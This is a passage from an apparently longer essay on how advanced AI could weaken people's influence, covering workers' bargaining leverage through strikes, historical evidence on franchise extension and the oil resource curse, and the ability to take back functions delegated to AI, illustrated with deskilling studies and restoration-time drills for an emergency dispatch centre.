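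Workers also have to be able to strike together. If the ruler thinks a strike has only an even chance of holding, its expected cost to him halves, and he refuses the concession once *m* reaches 40. He may also be able to break the strike by force. If that would cost him 20, he will refuse a concession of 30 even when *m* is zero and the economy would collapse without its workers. Relying on human police and soldiers raises the cost of force, partly because they may side with the strikers. AI that replaced only the police and soldiers could therefore end the concession, even if it replaced no other workers.

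Nothing in this arithmetic makes the workers' loss of leverage irreversible. If *m* fell back below 70, perhaps because the machines proved unreliable, they would regain their leverage and could demand the health service again. Their success would depend on whether they still had unions, savings to live on during a strike, and the skills to do the work.

### Why rulers grant rights

Influence may not depend entirely on leverage, because rulers might grant rights that last even after people become easy to ignore. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why. They argue that nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people, who would use it to tax them, because the elites feared revolution and could not make a believable promise of redistribution in any other way.

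In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most periods a revolution would gain the poor nothing, but with probability *q* a crisis makes it worthwhile. When a crisis comes, the elite can tax itself and give the money to the poor, or it can extend the vote to them. The poor know that the payments will stop when the crisis ends. The vote is worth more to them because it lets them set taxes in every later period.

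Whether the elite has to go that far depends on how often crises occur. Suppose that a revolution would be worth 6 a year to the poor, and that the most the elite can transfer in a year is 10. If crises occur in eight years out of ten, payments average 8 a year and the poor have no reason to revolt. If crises occur in one year out of ten, payments average only 1, and nothing short of the vote will prevent a revolution. (This leaves out discounting and the payment made in the current crisis, both of which the full model includes.)

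Elites therefore make payments when the threat is constant and grant rights when it is rare. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state without first giving workers real political power, while Britain and France extended the vote. They circulated a correction in 2018 that is relevant to anyone working through the model.

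The argument implies that workers who expect AI to make their threat rare or remove it should be wary of payments that a government can stop, such as a basic income introduced by decree, and should press for lasting rights while a strike would still hurt. Those rights are worth pressing for only if they survive once the threat has gone. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that they do, since nobody in their model can take the vote away again. They defend this assumption on the ground that excluding people is relatively costly once they have the vote and parties have formed.

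French history suggests that democratic reforms are not always hard enough to reverse. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1849, restrictions in 1850 took the vote from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the year after. His regime collapsed after defeat in the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 and the unrest that followed, and the Third Republic replaced it.

In other places, gaining the vote has helped people keep it. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, find that areas of England and Wales that gained representation in 1832 later sent more petitions, partly because their civic groups became stronger. Organised citizens make it harder for a government to take the vote away, even if it no longer fears a revolution.

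Nobody can say with much confidence how long rights would last if the threat went away for good, because in every historical case it could return. If a government had a 2 per cent chance each year of abolishing free elections, the chance of losing them would reach 50 per cent after about 34 years. Several generations have lived with risks of that sort and won back the rights they lost. People without leverage might keep their rights for just as long, but they would be much less likely to recover them after losing them.

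### Riots and the Great Reform Act

The best evidence that threats can win reforms comes from England. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, studied the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more people the vote and gave growing industrial cities seats in Parliament. Between the elections of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers across the countryside joined the Swing riots. The 1831 election was in effect a referendum on reform, with the Whigs and Radicals in favour and most Tories against.

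Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Allowing for earlier support and local conditions, the share of seats that reformers won was 0.47 percentage points higher for each extra riot. Reformers' average share rose from 42.9 per cent to 56.6, and the estimate implies that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1. They call this about half of the increase, though on these figures it is nearer two-fifths. Their other methods give effects two to five times as large.

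Places with more riots might have been moving towards reform anyway. Aidt and Franck tested this by checking whether the riots "predicted" the 1830 result, from before the riots peaked, and found no significant relationship. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away had no significant effect either, which fits the idea that voters reacted to violence they had seen for themselves. Because the riots spread by road from the Kent village of Sevenoaks, Aidt and Franck could also use each constituency's travel time from Sevenoaks to isolate differences in rioting that had little to do with local politics. A regional shock that followed the same roads could still skew this estimate, but they know of no evidence for one.

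The study supports the claim that fear moved people who held power, but it gives less support to the idea that people with leverage get what they want. A group's leverage can bring about a reform that mostly benefits others. The labourers who rioted did not gain the vote. The Act gave it to better-off householders and tenants, and raised the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. The Whig government also put the riots down by force, with the tacit support of the Tories.

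In *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, a study of the votes on the Act, Aidt and Franck also find that reform had some popular support, so fear was not its only cause. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that credible threats led to pre-emptive reform outside Britain, in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa. All of this evidence concerns unrest, so it shows the leverage people have when they withhold consent, but not what would happen if nobody needed their labour.

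### Oil and democracy

Oil comes closer to testing that, because it gives a government money that most of its citizens did not help earn. Researchers have published hundreds of studies of oil's political effects since 2001 (Ross 2015, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*), and their findings do not all agree.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) argued that earlier studies had mistaken other differences between countries for the effect of oil. For example, a country with weak institutions might fail to develop other industries, and so depend on oil because it was badly governed. They assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. They found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited or were unaffected.

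Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s and wrong about the years since. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. A few international companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept new terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it, or five times the rate if "significant" means at least $500 per person.

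They also objected to how Haber and Menaldo classified the 53 countries. Most of these countries became more democratic over time, but countries without oil became more democratic still, so the trend in the first group alone can't show what effect oil had.

Andersen and Ross have the stronger argument, since a curse that works through government revenue could hardly appear before governments received the revenue. Their comparison does not rule out other explanations of the period after 1980. Much of the world's oil is in the Middle East and North Africa, and sceptics think the region's particular history explains much of the pattern.

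Oil had been valuable for decades before it helped autocrats to stay in power. It began to do so in the 1970s, when profits that had gone mainly to companies started going to governments. If AI profits go mainly to companies, a government may still need its citizens' taxes for some time. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become the new rentiers and governments to tax them, in which case the companies would gain leverage over the state as ordinary taxpayers lost it.

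The effect of oil also seems to be reversible. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries after their oil production peaked. Ten years later, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to other countries, and by about 20 points among the larger producers. Rulers apparently start to give way to people once they need them again. This counts against the idea that lost leverage is always permanent, but it is only limited reassurance about AI, which has no equivalent of oil running out.

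Norway shows that a country can avoid the curse altogether. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, close to the proportion that the Democratic Republic of Congo gets from mining, and has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public fund, or over $300,000 per inhabitant. It also ranks second on the United Nations' Human Development Index. Drago and Laine's revenue test would therefore have raised the alarm about one of the best-governed countries in the world. They attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before finding oil. They also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already highly democratic did not.

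Norway is good evidence that institutions can withstand a large fall in a government's dependence on its citizens, but weaker evidence that they could withstand the end of that dependence. About 70 per cent of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on people's work, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, the courts and the army. In terms of the strike example, oil raised Norway's *m*, but a general strike there would still be a disaster for any government.

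### Soldiers

Military service may be the oldest form of leverage. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a 2024 study by MacInnes and colleagues on how competition between states shapes societies. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Once smiths learned to work iron, rulers could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power became less centralised and economic inequality fell.

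The sequence is consistent with rulers making concessions to the people who fight for them. But it covers many centuries in which a lot besides weapons changed, so the effect of iron can't be isolated. Modern cases are easier to date. Acemoglu and Robinson trace the arrival of full democracy in Germany in 1919 to the danger of revolution after its armies collapsed on the Western Front in 1918. That collapse also discredited the old regime and left the country exhausted, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the soldiers' leverage.

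Soldiers have leverage because they can refuse to fight a foreign enemy or to fire on a crowd at home. Autonomous weapons would weaken both forms of leverage, but may weaken the second sooner, since machines that could not defeat a foreign army might still be able to disperse a crowd.

### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income is the fraction of national income that workers receive as wages, salaries and benefits. It seems a natural way to track leverage because statistical agencies already publish it, though even its trend depends on the figures one chooses. Kulveit and colleagues say the American share has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, use official figures that show a fall from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019. Their series ends there, before companies began using generative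 AI on any scale.

Autor and Kausik show that workers can be better off when their share of output falls. The average hourly wage is labour's share multiplied by output per hour. If a factory produces goods worth £100 per worker per hour and 60 per cent goes to labour, the wage is £60. If new machines raise output to £130 and labour's share falls to 50 per cent, the wage rises to £65. Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives workers the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When labour's share is above that level, automation that reduces it raises the wage.

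They estimate that the share is above that level in all 12 of the rich countries they studied. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in labour's share goes with a rise of about 2.4 per cent in the average wage, and the falling share accounts for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These results apply to falls caused by better technology or more capital. If the share falls because a few companies have gained the power to overcharge customers or underpay staff, wages should fall too. The average wage can also rise while many people's pay goes down. The estimates come from decades in which machines mostly took over particular tasks, so they may not hold for AI that can do nearly all tasks.

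A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence that workers are getting poorer. It is also weak evidence that they are losing leverage, because it measures what employers pay for work rather than what they would lose without it. The six night controllers at the electricity company earn a tiny share of the region's income, yet they could stop the power supply by walking out. By contrast, a law firm may spend most of its revenue on staff whom software could replace next month.

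The formula that Autor and Kausik use shows how much the two can differ. It includes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. They estimate it at 0.92 for the United States. At any value below 1, output falls to zero if everyone stops working, whether labour's share was 60 per cent or 10 per cent. In the strike example, *m* would be zero in both cases. If AI pushed the elasticity above 1, the economy could produce something without any workers, and *m* would begin to rise.

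The share is more informative about partial strikes. With an elasticity of exactly 1, a strike by half of all workers reduces output by about 34 per cent when labour's share is 60 per cent, but by only 7 per cent when it is 10 per cent. These formulas describe ordinary changes in employment and are not reliable for predicting the effects of a strike this large. They still show that workers with a low share could have hardly any leverage unless they all act together, in which case they could have plenty.

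A government or union could measure leverage much more directly by looking at what happens when people are absent. If a port loses 80 per cent of its traffic during a dockers' strike one year and 30 per cent during a similar strike five years later, the dockers' leverage has fallen, whatever has happened to their pay. Strikes are, however, too rare and too varied to produce an annual statistic.

### Votes and ownership

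People who can't threaten to withhold their labour may still have votes and property. Governments in most rich countries already attend to some groups that do little paid work, such as pensioners. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could still share in growth through investments, redistribution or a basic income even if labour's share of income fell towards zero. Citizens who own shares in the companies that run the AI have an income that doesn't depend on anyone needing their work, and perhaps a say in what those companies do.

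Votes and property rights both need enforcement. A share is worth something because a court will order the company to pay its dividends and officials will seize its assets if it refuses. An election removes a president only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers obey the winner. People do these jobs today, so anyone who wants to ignore the rules must persuade many of them to cooperate. If AI systems do the jobs, the rules may hold only as long as whoever controls those systems wants them to.

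This reply shows only that formal rights depend on something outside themselves, which need not be the economic value of human labour. AI systems that carried out court orders and refused unlawful commands could enforce a pensioner's right to vote or receive a dividend at least as reliably as human officials, who have taken part in many coups. The disagreement is then about who controls the enforcers and whether anyone can secretly change their instructions. A country could enforce rights reliably even if its workers had very little leverage, and its police could ignore the courts even if workers had a great deal.

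Ownership also protects only those who own something. Autor and Kausik describe a best case in which workers invest their higher wages and so receive part of the growing income from capital, but they point out that ownership is currently very uneven. Landlords and energy companies would still have things that AI companies need, so they would keep their leverage long after most people had lost theirs. Norway's fund avoids this problem by holding the money for everyone. But no Norwegian can sell her $300,000 share of the fund or vote it at a shareholders' meeting, so her influence over it depends on elections.

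Voters may also act well before their leverage disappears. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) reviews evidence that automation has tended to increase support for anti-establishment right-wing parties, even where displaced workers could claim benefits. Governments therefore have reason to fear the voters whom AI displaces. But many of these parties do not favour more generous benefits, so those voters may not win the protection they would need later.

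International competition limits what even a sympathetic government can do. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind rivals that spend the money on more AI. Its government might want to do everything its citizens voted for and still cut their payments a little every year. Voters could replace that government, but the next one would face the same rivals.

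## The capacity to take delegated functions back

People's capacity to take delegated functions back depends on whether they could manage without the AI if they had to. It differs from bargaining leverage, which depends on whether the people who run AI still need everyone else.

People often delegate without losing influence. A surgeon who lets a trainee close a wound can step in at any moment. If her hands have become too unsteady to hold a needle, the trainee makes the same stitches, but now she depends on him. By this measure, delegating is a way to use influence, but people lose that influence if they can't revoke the delegation.

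The ability to take a function back is useful even to people who never do so. If the supplier of a city's bus timetabling software doubles its price, the city can refuse if it could plan the timetables itself again within a month. If that would take three years, the city will probably pay, even if its contract lets it leave at any time.

One exception is a gambler who bars herself from every betting site for five years, because she gives up a choice to get what she wants. But she knows what she is giving up and for how long, whereas an organisation that lets its last experienced staff retire may never have decided to depend on AI.

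### What taking a function back requires

Suppose an AI system runs an emergency dispatch centre on its own, answering every call, judging its urgency and sending ambulances. To take this work back, people first have to notice that something is wrong. They would notice a crash within minutes because the phones would go dead, but if the system began to underestimate the urgency of chest pain in women, the error might go unnoticed for months because ambulances would still arrive.

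Someone then needs the authority to switch to human operation. A night manager doesn't really have that authority if they have to wake a director, who then has to ring a lawyer about the supplier's contract. The centre also needs people who can do the work, with radios, maps and an up-to-date record of where each ambulance is. If that record exists only inside the AI system, even excellent dispatchers will have to start by ringing round the crews. There must also be enough time to make the switch before patients come to serious harm.

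Strength in one of these parts can't make up for the absence of another. A centre with forty excellent dispatchers and no radios can't send an ambulance, so an average score across the parts would be misleading. A better test of take-back capacity is whether human operation can be restored in less time than the longest outage people can tolerate.

Suppose the dispatch centre can tolerate an eight-hour outage, because neighbouring centres can answer its calls for that long before their own patients suffer. Its former dispatchers now have other jobs in the ambulance service. It would take half an hour to confirm a fault and decide what to do, two and a half hours to bring the dispatchers in, and an hour to set up the radios and locate the ambulances. That makes four hours, so the centre passes the test with four hours to spare.

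Over the next few years the former dispatchers retire or move away. The centre would now have to borrow dispatchers from another county and teach them the local roads and hospitals, which brings the total to twelve hours, four more than the test allows. AI made 100 per cent of the decisions both before and after the dispatchers left, so anyone who tracked only decision share would have missed the change.

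The centre could also fail the test without losing any staff. If the neighbouring centres adopt the same AI system, one fault could stop all of them at once, and the tolerable outage might shrink from eight hours to a few minutes. The centre's manager might not know about the change.

When a fault goes unnoticed, recovery time should be counted from when the harm begins. If the system has misjudged chest pain for three months, a four-hour changeover comes too late for many patients, however well the dispatchers carry it out. Somebody also has to decide what counts as restoring the service, preferably before an outage. If AI has allowed the centre to answer three times as many calls as its old staff could, including calls about sore throats, people may be able to take back only the emergency calls, which might be acceptable.

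A backup AI system from another supplier would let the centre tolerate a longer outage, perhaps an indefinite one. Patients would be safer, and the city could dismiss its first supplier. But people would be no better able to run the service themselves, so the backup wouldn't help if they wanted to stop using AI for this work.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators stood by for emergencies. Designers automated the work because they thought operators were unreliable, and then left those operators the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate.

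An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual, because the usual actions may not fix the problem, but the operator has lost practice because of automation. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct, which makes it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own mistake. Bainbridge argued that someone who has spent a long time watching an automated process may have become inexperienced again.

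The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop one, but an operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching for faults is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they show. An automatic alarm can detect faults, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. If the company bought the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no sound basis for choosing which of its decisions to reject.

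She also saw that the problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, so the company still benefits from skills that it no longer develops and can't expect their successors to have.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, giving them time in a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to concentrate on general strategies for solving problems rather than on responses to particular faults. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice on the job.

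### Skills that experts stop using

Bainbridge did not measure how much skill operators lose. Later researchers have tried to, with mixed results.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound, although only two of them ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots how to move the controls.

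The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of where they were. All 16 had learned to navigate without the flight computer, but none still practised it. Without the computer, four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the minimum altitude, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers recorded.

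The researchers also switched off the warning system and introduced faults into the instruments. Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many did not deal with it well. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots strayed from their assigned altitude, including all five who had not checked the other altimeters. Noticing a fault is therefore not enough to take back control, even for people with decades of experience.

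Casner and colleagues could not say how much skill the pilots had lost, because they had not tested them earlier in their careers and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more in the simulator made more navigation errors, so some of the errors may reflect poor attention on the day. But the pattern matches a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of their position.

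The most widely discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced it to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months afterwards.

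The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives this fall a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. But nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises other weaknesses that critics have found. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two related measures, including the number of adenomas per examination, did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had become worse at finding them. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over years, so the doctors may instead have been paying less attention.

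A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 per cent before AI and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI and was 36.3 per cent after it, but the remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

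Pedersen and colleagues followed each doctor for longer, which makes their result more convincing than the Polish one. But it doesn't rule out a loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring.

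### Skills that people never learn

The pilots and the experienced doctors learned their work before machines took over part of it. Bainbridge's later generations have to learn with the machines already there, and may never acquire the skills. Some researchers call this "never-skilling" to distinguish it from losing a skill, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026).

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested for it with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised maths in four 90-minute sessions, covering about 15 per cent of the semester's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some had GPT Base, an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but drew on teachers' advice and gave hints instead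 of answers. The rest had only textbooks and notes.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which students with GPT Base did 48 per cent better than the textbook group in practice but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. Students with GPT Tutor did 127 per cent better in practice, but in the exam they did neither detectably worse nor clearly better than the textbook group. The result suggests that what people ask AI to do for them matters more than whether they use it. The experiment covered a few hours of one subject at one school, so it is weak evidence about how people learn a profession.

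The best of the 2026 experiments, with 1,222 participants in all, are reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had had AI solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked unaided throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

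Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass with the AI's answers, so more of the weakest participants may have stayed in the AI group. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, began with an unaided test to exclude people who couldn't do fractions. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 per cent against 77). It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

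The harm was concentrated among people who asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so motivation may explain some of the difference, even though the groups had done about equally well at the start. The sessions took about 15 minutes and the final problems came immediately after people lost the AI, so the experiments can't show whether they would still do worse a week later.

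Other experiments have had mixed results. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes one by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned to use a new programming library. Those with AI scored about 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, and those without it scored 67 per cent. Fan describes another, by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an AI assistant raised people's unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later.

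Larger studies cover longer periods but have no random assignment. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a study of 30 months of records for 26,811 Chinese secondary students, which estimated that adopting AI raised homework scores and lowered closed-book exam scores. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. Students spent less time on the maths problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones, as one would expect if some of them were getting the answers from AI.

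Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't support a claim about whole populations in either direction, and that seems right. To settle the matter, researchers would have to compare the decisions people make without AI after long use of it with those they would have made if they had never used it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines the effect on skill by this comparison. The Polish study has no group of doctors who continued to work without AI.

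These studies also measure how well people perform without AI, but the restoration-time test depends on how quickly they could return to an adequate standard. A doctor whose detection rate has fallen by six points might recover it after a week of practice, or never. The difference matters to a hospital that wants to be able to stop using AI.

### Why a better system can leave a weaker reserve

An organisation can lose the capacity to take functions back even if its managers understand Bainbridge's argument. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both an automated checker and human reviewers to find errors. Its managers know that reviewers lose skill without practice, and they decide how much practice to pay for. When the checker improves, extra human skill catches fewer additional errors, so the managers pay for less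 practice.

In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75 per cent when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker detects 99.3 per cent while it works but only 21.5 per cent when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. It starts retraining at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods. Its managers have still minimised their expected costs, because the checker rarely fails and is very good when it works.

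If the managers had required reviewers to always be able to catch at least half of the errors, their costs would have been about 15 per cent higher. Alternatively, reviewers could compensate during the failure by flagging more work as suspicious. If the share of false alarms rose from 5 to 20 per cent, detection would rise from 21.5 to 50.6 per cent with no extra skill. Dispatchers who are out of practice could similarly send an ambulance whenever they are in doubt, as long as there are enough ambulances.

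Gan and Gan also show why a promise to retrain people does not count as a reserve. Suppose a dispatch service needs ten capable people at all times, trainees take four months to become useful, and the service loses 10 per cent of its capability each month. It has to start with the equivalent of nearly 14 people, because three months of losses will reduce them to ten before the first trainees can help. A service that starts with exactly ten will fall short even if it begins training on the first day.

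All of these figures come from a model with assumed values. Its central assumption is that human skill adds something while the checker is working, but adds less as the checker improves. Some tools may have the opposite effect. For example, a more detailed scan could make an expert's interpretation more valuable.

### Measuring reversibility with drills

Moon and Boudreaux call an organisation's ability to restore human decision-making its "reversibility capacity" and recommend benchmarking it. To keep this capacity, an organisation has to maintain human expertise, institutional knowledge and the arrangements people use to deliberate and decide.

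A drill is the most direct way to measure this capacity. The dispatch centre could hold one at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Human dispatchers would answer recorded calls while the AI continued to handle the real ones, and an observer would time each stage. The table shows invented results for two drills held two years apart.

| Stage | What the observer times | First drill | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
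| Noticing | From the start of a simulated fault until someone reports it | 20 minutes | 1 hour |
| Authority | Until someone entitled to do so orders the switch | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| People | Until enough dispatchers are at their desks | 2 hours 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Equipment and records | Until the radios work and the dispatchers know where the ambulances are | 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes |
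| Total | | 4 hours | 7 hours |

The centre passes both times because it can tolerate a restoration time of eight hours. But restoration takes three hours longer the second time, and at that rate the centre will fail within a year. Its managers know this in advance, and they also know that half of the extra time goes to getting people to their desks. Paying a few former dispatchers to stay on call might be enough to fix the problem.

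The drill should continue after the changeover so that observers can measure how many calls the dispatchers rank correctly, how many they can take in an hour and how long they can keep going. Six tired people might run the centre well until lunchtime and have nobody to replace them. If the managers announce the date in advance, staff will prepare, and the result will show the best the centre can do.

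Silent faults need a different test, in which managers plant known errors, as in the bank's test of its loan officers. Gan and Gan suggest doing this both with and without the automated checker. Reviewers' results without the checker show how much skill they have. If they miss errors with the checker that they would have caught alone, they are deferring to it. Repeating the test shows how fast the skill fades, and training records show how long it takes to replace.

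Some industries already have rules of this kind. Nuclear reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter to keep an active licence. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming, and all operators take an operating test each year. American airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that the rule for pilots mainly exercises the hand-eye skills they are least likely to forget.

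Other rules are vaguer. Gan and Gan point out that the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but doesn't specify how they should stay competent once AI does the routine work. In 2013 the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

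### How much capacity is worth keeping

Most of the skills people have handed to machines are no great loss. Few drivers could start a car with a hand crank, and they don't need to practice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* weighs the small and contested evidence of AI deskilling against a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite. Under the restoration-time test, people can let a skill go if they could do without the function for years or have another way of getting it done.

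Some skills are harder to judge because people no longer need them to do the work but still need them to check it. A pharmacist never has to multiply by hand, but a feel for numbers may help her notice that a dose is ten times too large. An organisation that asks only whether anyone still uses a skill could discard one it needs for checking.

A small reserve of experts may be enough for many of the functions that matter. Suppose ten cities share one team of dispatchers, which can run one centre at a time, and each city's AI system fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, two or more cities will need the team on the same day only about a day and a half each year. The cities get most of the protection of having their own teams for roughly a tenth of the cost. But if all ten use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, nine cities will have no dispatchers on three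 or four days a year.

A reserve can also have enough people overall but too few in a particular role. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a large AI conference, where submissions rose by about 60 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The number of reviewers more than doubled, but the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, grew by only 32 per cent. Someone who counted everyone involved would have concluded that the conference had plenty of people. A reserve of dispatchers with no one able to supervise them would have the same weakness.

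Regular practice may take fewer resources than keeping a separate reserve. In the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI left them with almost twice the capability they would otherwise have had.

AI might also help people to relearn what they have forgotten. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues with 968 participants, who practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures, which is a large effect. Customer-support agents who had worked with AI also kept part of their gains in productivity when the system went down, according to *When AI performs, what remains?*

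Faster relearning matters most where people have time to use it. If an AI tutor cut the dispatch centre's restoration time from twelve hours to nine, the centre would still fail the test. But if a tutor cut the training of new planners from a year to four months, a planning department that can manage for six months without its software could let its old experts go and still pass.

The tutor also has to be available and trustworthy when people need it. A fault or cyberattack that disables the city's AI systems may disable the tutor too. If the city is leaving its supplier because it no longer trusts the model, it shouldn't let that model train the new dispatchers. Another company's model could train them, and so could a few retired dispatchers if someone has kept a good set of recorded calls.

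## Power to reach goals, and the view that only outcomes matter

A city might lose the ability to run its own dispatch centre forever and still get an ambulance to every patient in time. It would fail the restoration-time test, but many residents would say they had lost nothing, because they wanted ambulances, not the ability to send them. Some writers agree, and measure influence by what people can bring about, whoever does the work. Others go further and hold that influence matters only because it tends to lead to good outcomes.

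### Control as setting and reaching goals

Most discussions of "loss of control" are about people losing control of AI systems. Chin and colleagues object that these discussions often leave unclear how people would then lose the things they care about. Controlling one thing also doesn't guarantee getting another. They give the example of a farmer who has an excellent harvest but can't cook, and so still goes hungry.

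This is why they define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, where a goal is any state of the world that someone wants. The definition excludes results that come from luck, such as winning a lottery, and results that would happen anyway, such as the sunrise.

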